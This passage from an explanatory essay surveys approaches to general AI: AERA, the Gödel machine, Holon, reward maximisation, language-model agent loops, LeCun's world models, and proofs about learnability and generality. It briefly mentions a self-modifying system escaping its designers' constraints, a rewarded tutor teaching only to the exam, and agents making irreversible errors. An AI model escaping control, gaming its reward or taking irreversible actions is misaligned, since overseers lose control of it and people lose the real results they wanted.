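| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Length of the recorded test | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
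| Mistakes found | None | None |

The programmers gave S1 commands for moving its hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with models of their effects. They also supplied categories such as colour, type of object and each person's role. One of S1's goals was to please the interviewer, which they defined as hearing "thank you" or a new question. In the second experiment, S1 also had models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the other person to speak and rewarded the other person for speaking. The programmers gave S1 no grammar, but they limited its speech recogniser to the 100 words because the recogniser made too many errors.

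S1 learned to play both roles. It took turns, pointed when it said "there", and used "it" for the object that had most of its attention. In the second experiment, it answered questions in complete sentences and interrupted when the interview ran over time. It also discovered that asking someone to move a block is another way to get it moved. A statistical search for sequences that recur with similar timing found the same simple turn-taking patterns between S1 and a person as between two people, though two people also produced more complex ones.

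It is impressive that a system that started with so little learned word order, gestures and timing together through one mechanism, with no hand-written module for any of them. But the test was easier than "no mistakes" suggests. S1 learned by watching two of its developers, who tried not to make errors, and one of them was its partner in the test. Nivel and colleagues expected that S1 would have needed well over 20 hours of watching to learn from incorrect language. They also let S1 keep watching until it performed without mistakes, so the short tests that followed mainly confirmed a level it had already reached.

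Both experiments used the same kind of scene, so S1 did not have to apply its skills to another topic or an unrelated task. The tests also could not distinguish knowing about recycling from producing the right remembered sentence at the right moment. Another concern is that the second experiment took 480 times as much watching time for roughly eight times as many words, although its sentences and gestures were also more complex.

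The experiments in the 2013 report did not test the most ambitious form of self-improvement, despite the report's title. AERA can record how it reaches a goal and model its own operation, which should allow it to manage its workload better. That part of the software worked, but S1 did not use it and improved only by learning about interviews. The 2014 account adds that AERA had difficulty with hidden causes and with relations such as similarity, because it learned only when it observed something it had not predicted. The account left the questions of generality and scale to later prototypes.

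Some of the later work addresses these gaps. Thórisson's publication list includes two prize-winning papers from the 2024 AGI conference, one on using analogy to generalise causal knowledge and one on planning and explanation through argument. The list's summaries of key papers from 2019 onwards mostly cover definitions and theories, and none describes a new demonstration as ambitious as the interviews. The 2020 theory also predicts that a learner can work in any domain only if its seed refers to things the learner can observe from the start, and if each new phenomenon has something in common with what the learner already knows.

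### The Gödel machine, which needs a proof first

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the AERA report, had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, which has a much stricter rule for changing itself. It begins with a program for its ordinary work, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. It rewrites itself only after proving that the change would bring more expected reward than leaving its code alone and continuing to search. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the program that searches for proofs.

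Suppose the Gödel machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. A rewrite would take 2 hours and raise its earnings to 1.1 points an hour, for a total of 98 × 1.1 = 107.8 points instead of 100. An ordinary program could make the change based on this estimate, but the Gödel machine must first derive the figures from its axioms and prove that waiting for another rewrite would not give a higher expected total.

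Requiring a proof protects the machine from changes that only look good, provided that the axioms are true, but few people could write true axioms about even an ordinary household. Some useful changes may also have no proof, a limit that follows from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the design as a theoretical endpoint, proposed long before any system could plausibly attempt it.

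AERA takes the opposite risk by forming a model after a single surprise and testing it later. The models are small, so a wrong model about buses does little harm and is easy to delete, but a wrong model about the drum could kill the cat before any evidence came in. Simulating a plan first reduces this danger, but the simulation relies on the same learned models.

### Holon and work on command

Two members of the AERA team later turned from self-improvement to industrial automation. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines general intelligence by the ability to do "work on command". In its example, a factory system is assembling one product when someone tells it to stop, gives it the specification of another product and some new tools, and lists the defects to avoid. A general system should start on the new product immediately, using whatever it already knows. The further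 this ability extends, the more general the system is.

The definition requires a system to respond to a change in its task or surroundings at any time, accept constraints as well as goals, and reuse relevant knowledge with little effort. Holon is meant to do this by keeping its knowledge of how the world works separate from its current goals and replanning whenever either changes. As in AERA, a failed prediction leads to a repair. The designers also want Holon to check whether a safety property, such as staying out of a forbidden part of the factory, still holds when several steps are combined into a plan.

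This is one of the more practical definitions of AGI, since a factory could time the changeover and count the faulty products. But it doesn't specify how different the second task must be. A machine that can switch between forty kinds of chair responds to commands, but few people would call it generally intelligent. The paper also argues against neural networks on the grounds that a network with fixed weights cannot adapt to a new task without retraining, which large language models have since disproved. It explains Holon's principles but doesn't report any test of how well Holon works.

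Steunebrink and colleagues describe their aim as "AI as tool", not "AI as organism". Some critics think this difference determines whether a system is autonomous at all.

### Goals from outside, and no body to keep alive

In a commentary on Thórisson and Helgasson in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Cristiano Castelfranchi called "goal autonomy" an important kind of autonomy. A system with it follows its own motives, whereas most machines carry out someone else's orders with some freedom over how and when. S1 lacked goal autonomy because its programmers decided that it should want to hear "thank you".

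Antonio Chella, who was also on the AERA team, objected that to be truly autonomous, an agent needs a body and must interact with the world through it, closely and over a long time. Chella gave the example of a starfish-shaped robot that moved at random to learn a model of its own body, and revised the model after damage. Another example was Ecobot, which looked for insects and recharged itself with energy from them. Chella complained that the architectures under review, by comparison, stayed more or less the same whatever happened to them.

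Chella's other examples show that a body is not enough for autonomy. Insects have remarkable bodies, but Chella did not think them good candidates because they lack cognitive abilities. Thórisson and Helgasson replied that they saw no reason intelligence should need a particular kind of body, and that an agent's development depends on learning as well as its body. The complaint about systems that never change applies only partly to AERA, which adds and deletes models as it runs but has a fixed executive.

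Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, draw a stronger conclusion from biology. They argue that an organism has goals of its own because it has to keep producing and repairing itself. They also argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have, and that algorithms therefore can't discover new uses as organisms do. The second argument is doubtful, because a program may find a use that nobody listed. S1, for example, found that it could move a block by talking. A defender could answer that S1 only recombined categories from its seed, so the open question is whether such recombination can ever produce something new enough.

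Thórisson compares designers who give a system its goals with evolution, which gave animals their drives to survive and reproduce. Animals did not choose those drives, so if having goals set from outside ruled out autonomy, animals would not be autonomous either.

The comparison is more convincing on where goals come from than on the point about staying alive. An animal that ignores its hunger will die, whereas S1 would have gone on existing even if nobody had ever thanked it. This difference may matter for whether a machine has interests of its own, but it is harder to see why it should limit the range of tasks a machine can learn.

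In their reply to another commentator, Thórisson and Helgasson also wrote that a fully autonomous system should make its own goals and decide whether to accept anyone else's. AERA meets this standard only for subgoals. Nivel and colleagues deliberately kept it from rewriting the part that manages its drives, because it might then escape its designers' constraints. They call the result "bounded autonomy".

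## Large trained models run in a loop

AERA's programmers kept its seed small, but they still wrote the executive, the drives and the rules for forming new models. Many machine-learning researchers think designers can leave out most of that too, because a large network with enough data and experience will develop whatever control structure its tasks require. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement-learning researcher, made the general case in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he argued that the biggest leaps in AI came from machines that learn with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge, while people kept trying to force their own intuitions into the algorithms.

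### One reward for every ability

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence as a whole. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Perception, memory and social skill all serve the same goal, so nobody needs to specify them separately. The choice of goal may hardly matter. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might eventually have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and start a pebble-collecting company.

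If this is right, the problem of joining separate abilities never arises. The best evidence Silver and colleagues offer is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Earlier researchers had used different methods for the openings, tactics and endgames of Go, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero received only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, and its skills developed together. The same method then learned chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues complain that cognitive architectures combine solutions to separate subproblems without a single goal to justify the choice of parts.

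Unlike most of life, though, Go has exact rules and a clear winner. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismissed the wider claim as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that its supporters kept asserting it without specific evidence. The claim is hard to refute, because whenever an agent fails to develop some ability, a defender can reply that its environment wasn't rich enough. Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They accept that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. A household robot that started from nothing and learned about washing machines purely by trial and error could kill many cats before it learned not to put them in the machine.

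### From human data to experience

Language models supplied much of the missing knowledge. Their developers train a large neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that reinforcement learning mastered games in the "era of simulation" but could not make the jump to open-ended problems. In the "era of human data", language models became very broad, but the field gave up agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

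Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn mainly from experience. An agent would learn from one long stream of events instead of many short conversations, and would act through programs, instruments and machines as well as by talking. It would plan by predicting the effects of its own actions. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks, whereas today an expert often judges a lesson before its effects are known. Users could still choose the goal. If someone asked for help getting fitter, a neural network could compute a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust how it combined them when the user was dissatisfied.

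Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning with a proof-checking system. But formal proofs can be checked quickly and with certainty, and the results of few other jobs can. For example, an AI tutor rewarded for exam marks may teach students only what the exam tests.

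*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) makes the same complaint and proposes a design. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, or watch another child and copy. Current AI mostly keeps these two kinds of learning apart. A system that only observes cannot decide what data to look for next and has trouble telling causes from coincidences, while one that learns only by acting needs a huge number of attempts. Observation can cut that number by providing a compact description of the world. One agent that had learned such a description from the pixels of Atari games did as well as an agent with hand-coded game states. The proposed design would add a third component, a meta-controller, to switch between the two kinds of learning and select the data. A process modelled on evolution would set the starting state of all three components.

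The proposal is a roadmap and does not include a working system. It also brings back a good deal of hand-designed architecture, because people would choose these three components, even if the system learned their contents.

### How a language model becomes a controller

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To make it act, developers put it inside a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The heater in the draughty room from the beginning of this account closes half the gap to 20 degrees at each step but never gets past 18. Suppose the owner asks a language-model agent to fix the problem.

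1. The harness assembles a text containing general instructions, the owner's request, and a description of each tool. Here the tools can read the temperature log, edit the heater's program, and run it for an hour. This text is the model's context, and the model has no other information about the job beyond what it learned in training.
2. The model writes some reasoning, one token at a time, followed by a request in a fixed format to read the log.
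3. The harness recognises the request and runs the tool. The model never touches the heater.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, in this case that the room stayed at 18 degrees all night, and runs the model again on the longer text.

On the next pass, the model might reason that the heater is too weak and ask to change the one-half to one, so that each step closes the whole gap. The harness edits the program, runs it, and reports that the room now settles at 19, where the heater adds one degree per step and the draught removes it. With this reading in its context, the model can work out that the room loses a fixed amount per step, so it restores the one-half and adds one extra degree per step. The temperature goes from 19 to 19.5, then 19.75, and approaches 20. The model then writes the owner a message with no tool request, and the harness stops.

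Nobody in the example wrote a rule for draughts. In symbols, if *h* is everything in the context, *a* an action and *o* its result, the loop is

aₜ = π(hₜ), and then hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ₊₁

where the plus signs mean adding text to the end. Silver and colleagues define an agent in the same way, as a function from its history to its next action. Here π is the trained model, which stays the same while the history grows.

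Learning to predict text doesn't automatically make a model good at acting in a loop. Silver and Sutton report that models first learned to use tools largely from human examples, and that developers have increasingly relied on execution feedback, in which the agent runs code and observes what happens. Some newer agents operate a computer through the same interface as a person, so their developers don't have to write a separate tool for every program.

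This arrangement eases the problem of the planner that could not use "70 per cent likely to be a cat". The harness can put those words into the context, and a single network then interprets them together with the goal and the plan, though it may do so badly.

This arrangement handles time less well. Silver and colleagues point out that while an agent decides whether to run from a lion, the lion attacks. A simple harness waits for the model to finish writing while the washing machine's drum keeps turning. To save the cat, the harness would need either a way to interrupt the model or a faster controller beneath it, as in Albus's hierarchy. These agents therefore depend partly on hand-written software for the sense of time that Thórisson and Nivel called for.

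### What lasts and what is lost

| | During a run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Grows with each action and result until the harness shortens it | Disappears unless the harness saves it |
| Changes made with tools | Persist | Persist |
| Saved notes | Help when they return to the context | Persist |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network) | Stay fixed | Stay fixed until developers train the model again |

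A context has a maximum length, so on a long job the harness has to drop old text or replace it with a summary. Suppose the summary records that the heater now works but leaves out the failed attempt that stopped at 19 degrees. If the owner later reports another problem, the agent may try that repair again. The heater's program is still saved in its file, but the context may no longer include the reason for the extra degree.

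Silver and Sutton observe that little or nothing usually carries over from one episode to the next. Dupoux and colleagues go further, writing that models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*". Human experts do the learning for them by collecting new data and building a new model.

That is right about the weights but too strong about behaviour. The heater agent changed its approach after reading "19 degrees", and Silver and Sutton count such adaptation within the context as learning. But the agent lacks a way to keep it. If the owner asks about the bedroom next week, the agent starts with the same weights and may begin with the same wrong guess. A saved note about draughts would help if the harness or the model retrieved it at the right moment, but it would supply a fact without making the model better at diagnosis. By contrast, Soar can store a new rule after solving a problem once,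 and AERA can add a model after one surprise.

A practical advantage of fixed weights is that customers run the same model the developers tested. An agent that updated its weights after every job would need retesting each time.

### Why language might be enough

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks language itself explains why these models are so broad, an argument Musser set out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026. Predicting the next word is one specific task, like playing chess, but Agüera y Arcas considers it special because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, to reliably continue sentences like "The room was at 20 degrees and lost a degree an hour, so after three hours it was at", a network has to do the subtraction somehow.

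Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would also solve a class of others. Once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of tasks, and it can use other programs for tasks it does poorly. In 2023 he and the textbook author Peter Norvig wrote that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

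People seem to be a counterexample, because human reasoning does not depend on language. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but says that language models have no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities.

The argument has two gaps. First, a network can predict text well on average and still fail at rare kinds of reasoning, because rare sentences add little to its average error. Second, breadth is not enough for control, because prediction alone gives an agent no principle for choosing actions, as Silver and colleagues pointed out in 2021. In the heater example, the choice of actions depends on a goal in the context and on training that rewards reaching goals, and neither comes from predicting text.

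Two of the AGI field's pioneers had other doubts. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and would learn better than people from far less text. Goertzel had tried OpenAI's new Astra model and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On that view, Goertzel's remark concerns the level Astra had reached, not its generality. Bach's objection is more serious for anyone who shares Wang's definition of intelligence, since a system that needs the whole internet is hardly working with insufficient knowledge.

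### LeCun's separate modules

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent roughly 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are a dead end. In a position paper, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent with a planned set of modules that would learn their contents largely from observation. LeCun (2023) describes the modules in slides for a talk, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains the role of the configurator:

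- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts future states.
- The cost module computes the agent's "discomfort".
- Short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
- The actor looks for the best sequence of actions.
- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

Each module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost, and use this to improve a plan before carrying it out. Suppose the draughty room is at 18 degrees and the agent has learned that the draught removes one degree per step. If it adds *u* degrees of heat, its world model predicts 17 + *u*. Let the cost be the square of the distance from 20, or (*u* − 3)². The agent first considers *u* = 1, which has a cost of 4. The slope there is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so more heat would lower the cost. If the agent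 raises *u* by a quarter of the slope's size each time, it tries 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, approaching 3, which would bring the room to 20. The distance halves each time, as it did for the first heater, but here the corrections happen inside the world model before any heat reaches the room.

A world model for a real house can't predict everything. LeCun wants it to predict an abstract description of what comes next, using a method called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). The robot needs to predict that the cat will leave the drum, but not where each hair will be. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese account of his talk at a computer-vision conference in September 2026, reports that he called predicting pixels a false problem.

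LeCun's design is closer to "Reward is enough" than the public quarrel over language models suggests. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with a learned world model, and LeCun's modules all serve one objective, the cost, which addresses the complaint about cognitive architectures. The disagreement is over whether people should fix the division into modules in advance and whether text is a good place to start. LeCun's agent would have a separate cost module and world model that an engineer could inspect or replace, which a language-model agent lacks. But its designers might have divided the mind in the wrong places, which is an old risk of the integrated route.

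By 2026 the programme was well funded. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and puts the stake of his startup, AMI Labs, at $1.03 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in July that he had left to build world models. Others are also turning to world models. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes them as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations in language models.

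The technical results are more modest. JEPA has versions for images and video, which Dupoux and colleagues list among the methods for learning by observation. According to Tech Times, preprints from LeCun's circle in late May included a proof about JEPA's target but also showed that current models are still brittle. In a paper with Dupoux and Malik, LeCun names the lack of effective methods for building such architectures at scale as one of three main roadblocks. The programme therefore has working components and a plausible plan, while language models already run in loops that people use every day. LeCun may still be right about the physical world, where a robot has to predict much that nobody has written down.

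### Do errors compound?

A common objection to language-model agents is that errors compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a 500-step task succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If they are not, the same average success rate of 99 per cent per step can produce very different completion rates. If the agent misunderstands one task in a hundred from the start and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others, it completes 99 per cent of its tasks. If it instead makes exactly one fatal mistake in every task of 100 steps, it completes none.

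The formula also assumes that no error is ever corrected, which is the opposite of how a control loop works. The heater agent's first repair was wrong, and the next reading showed that it was. Suppose an agent goes off track on 1 per cent of steps, and at each step off track has a 20 per cent chance of noticing and getting back. Over a long run it is on track for

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95 per cent

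of the time, and this figure does not fall as the run gets longer. Silver and colleagues gave the same reason for preferring learning through interaction to learning from a fixed body of data: an agent that acts can keep finding and correcting the most pressing holes in its knowledge.

Feedback has to be accurate to have this effect. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the agent will see 20, declare success and leave the room at 19. An agent that writes both a program and the test for it can make the same mistake in both. An early error can also stay in the context and mislead the agent at every later step, which would reduce the chance of recovery.

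Some errors can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If 1 per cent of steps contain an error and one error in ten is irreversible, the risk of an irreversible error is 0.1 per cent per step. The chance of avoiding one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 per cent, over 100 steps, and 37 per cent over 1,000. The original calculation therefore holds for irreversible errors, and feedback only postpones the problem unless the harness blocks dangerous actions or a person has to approve them. Long trials are needed to measure how often real agents recover from errors.

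### A proof that learning is intractable

The most sweeping objection is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no practical method can learn human-like or human-level cognition from data, however good the method or the data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves roughly as people do. The conditions are generous. The data contain no errors or bias, any learning method is allowed, and a suitable program definitely exists. The method need only succeed now and then, and the program it finds need only do slightly better than chance:

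Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *A*(*s*) is the program's response to situation *s*, *B*ₛ is the set of responses people might give, *B* is the set of all possible responses, and *n* is the length in bits of the situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². Suppose people might give 10 out of 1,000 possible responses, so a random guess is right 1 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program would have to be right only 1.01 per cent of the time.

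Van Rooij and colleagues call even this task intractable. If certain hard problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed, the resources the task requires grow so quickly with *n* that a method can work for trivial situations but be infeasible for realistic ones.

The proof is by contradiction and relies on a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. His problem concerns a stream of items, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is intractable. Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Someone could give it Hirahara's items as the situations and the labels as the behaviour, then test the resulting program on fresh items. Whether the program beat chance would show which case held. The method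 would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so it cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the near future will be "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests. They think the theorem counts against building a mind from separately learned parts as much as against training a single large network, because a fast way to make and join the parts would be a fast way to make the whole.

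Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof mistakenly substitutes Hirahara's items for human behaviour. The proof needs a method that works on any data a fast program could generate, including data designed to be unlearnable. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured, as when human chess moves follow the rules of chess.

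Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with ImageNet, a collection of images that programs learn to classify. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would make learning ImageNet intractable too, yet neural networks have learned it. They were helped by inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others, which suited natural images. The same substitution would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

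A defender of the proof might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and do complicated calculations on paper. If the data include the written steps, learning may be much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no method could learn to predict the result, but we would learn little about human intelligence from that failure.

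Guerzhoy's reply seems to refute the proof as it stands. It doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. A repaired theorem would also cover less than van Rooij and colleagues suggest, because it would be about learning to behave like people from examples of human behaviour. AGI in the founders' sense doesn't require a close match to people, and the kind of agent Silver and Sutton propose would also learn from the results of its own actions.

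## Objections to generality and to the single system

When Wang and Goertzel introduced the proceedings of the 2006 workshop, they answered eight common doubts about their field. On Wang's list, the doubters say that AGI can't be built, that general intelligence doesn't exist, that a specialised system will always beat a general one, that existing AI already covers AGI, that the work is premature, that the whole idea is hype, that the research leads nowhere, and that AGI would be dangerous. The second doubt is the most basic, because nobody can build an artificial version of something that cannot exist. A newer objection, not on the list, is that general ability is possible but could come from many separate systems with no single controller.

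### No free lunch

The mathematical case against general intelligence is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. It concerns how well a learner does on cases it has not seen.

Suppose the household robot enters a strange laundry room and finds two buttons, A and B. Each button either stops the drum or doesn't. The robot has tried A and has to guess what B does. There are four possible worlds, and also four possible rules for guessing B from the result of A:

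| Does A stop the drum? | Does B? | Guess "same as A" | Guess "opposite of A" | Always guess yes | Always guess no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every rule is right in two of the four worlds. The robot learns nothing about B from trying A, because whatever the result, B works in one of the two remaining worlds and not in the other.

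The same result holds in larger examples. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of predicting on three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 ways of predicting each morning from the ones before. Each of the 128 makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Across all eight histories, a method that expects the past to continue therefore scores no better on average than one that expects it to reverse.

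*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks count and how often each comes up, because a learner that does well on some tasks must do badly on others. Even then, the learner is general only relative to that specification.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the theorem still applies when a system learns from experience which rules work. Suppose the robot has visited 100 laundry rooms, and the rule "B does the same as A" held in all of them. Across all possible sequences of 101 rooms that start with those 100, each of the four kinds of room comes last equally often, so the rule is right about the last room in exactly half of the sequences.

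The same difficulty applies to evolution, because past success cannot by itself justify a learner's assumptions about the future. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that are born with a fixed response to each of 19 signals and die if they respond wrongly to the day's signal. If the first generation contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance when a new signal appears on the fourth.

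### A universe where nothing can be learned

All these counts give every possible world the same weight. For the robot, this means assuming that a coin toss decided what each button does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early reply by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that learning is by definition impossible in such a universe. Lattimore and Hutter make the same point in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) with the example that, after a thousand years of blue skies, equal weights would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

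If the weights are unequal, the rules are no longer equally accurate. If the buttons do the same thing in 90 per cent of laundry rooms, "same as A" is right 90 per cent of the time and "opposite of A" is right 10 per cent of the time.

Wolpert answered that anyone who relies on a rule has to show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he had at least as much to prove, since he gave no good reason for weighting all possible worlds equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole worlds. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Wolpert never held that all methods perform equally well in practice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) ties a method's performance to how well it is "aligned" with the real world.

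A weaker version of the theorem still holds. For any method that goes straight from data to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard methods have the user supply this bias explicitly, as a model given along with the data. The model might be the assumption that buttons on the same panel work alike. These methods are mathematically guaranteed to give good results relative to the model. This is sensible for a single application, but it doesn't help a general-purpose system much, because there may be no user to choose a model for each new domain. Such a system needs a bias that suits most of the domains it will meet.

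Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for short programs, which is the idea behind Solomonoff induction and AIXI. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, as AIXI's critics showed, so Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs draw on everything the learner already has access to, including other languages, software and stored data. They prove that a rival predictor can do substantially better than this ideal predictor only if its code already contains extra information about the data, as it would if someone had hidden the answers in it.

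No computer can run the ideal, so no real system gets the guarantee. Hutter, who invented AIXI, also has an obvious interest in the result. But neural networks show signs of a similar bias toward simplicity. A disproportionately large share of a wide network's settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random search among the settings that fit the data tends to find a simple function. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this preference extends to short programs in general.

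The theorem rules out a learner that would do well in every logically possible world. This matters less than it seems, because the worlds the proof depends on mostly have no regularities, and nobody is trying to build a machine for those worlds.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun disputes the common view that human beings prove general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called human generality an illusion in a December 2025 podcast. As an example, he said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

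Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

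Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is no longer especially hard to write a program that beats him. They think evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and that people fail to notice what they can't do, such as finding their way by echolocation as bats do. As for Turing machines, they reply that a brain with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, whatever it could do without those limits.

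A mind can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but that fraction is a poor measure of generality. If a problem depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 combinations of facts and 2^1,024 (more than 10³⁰⁸) possible functions that assign each combination a yes or a no. Almost all of these functions have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise it case by case. Being unable to do better does not make anyone less intelligent in any useful sense.

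Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop could try every possible learning program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that limits belong in the definition. The important measure seems to be the range of worthwhile tasks a system can learn in a reasonable time.

This is close to the goal they propose, a "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They say their definition is most similar to one by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. But they object to calling this "general", so much of the dispute is about that word.

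The rest is a real disagreement about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an agent with finite energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, so a specialist will outperform a generalist. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. They point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which succeeded by concentrating on that one problem.

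The energy argument assumes that work on one task does not help with the others. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of training to divide among 100 tasks. Separate specialists would get 10 hours each. If the tasks have a lot in common, the developer could instead spend 900 hours on what they share and one hour on each task, so that each benefits from 901 hours. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared training can help related tasks but warn that it can do harm when tasks compete for room in the same network. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, and there is no theorem that predicts it in advance.

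They also allow that one system might match the specialists if it were divided internally, as in networks that send each input through only some of their parameters. This concedes more than they seem to think, because the founders of the AGI field required only that a system's parts share knowledge, goals and resources, not that every part do the same job.

If human abilities are partly an accident of evolution, they are also an awkward standard for judging machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike those seen in people. They reject the idea that machines can be ranked below or above humans on a single scale.

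### What the g factor measures

Another argument for general intelligence comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Charles Spearman, who discovered this early in the twentieth century, summarised the pattern in a single number, the general factor, *g*. According to Wang, this idea inspired the concept of AGI. If the human mind had one general ability behind all the others, engineers might hope to build a machine with one too.

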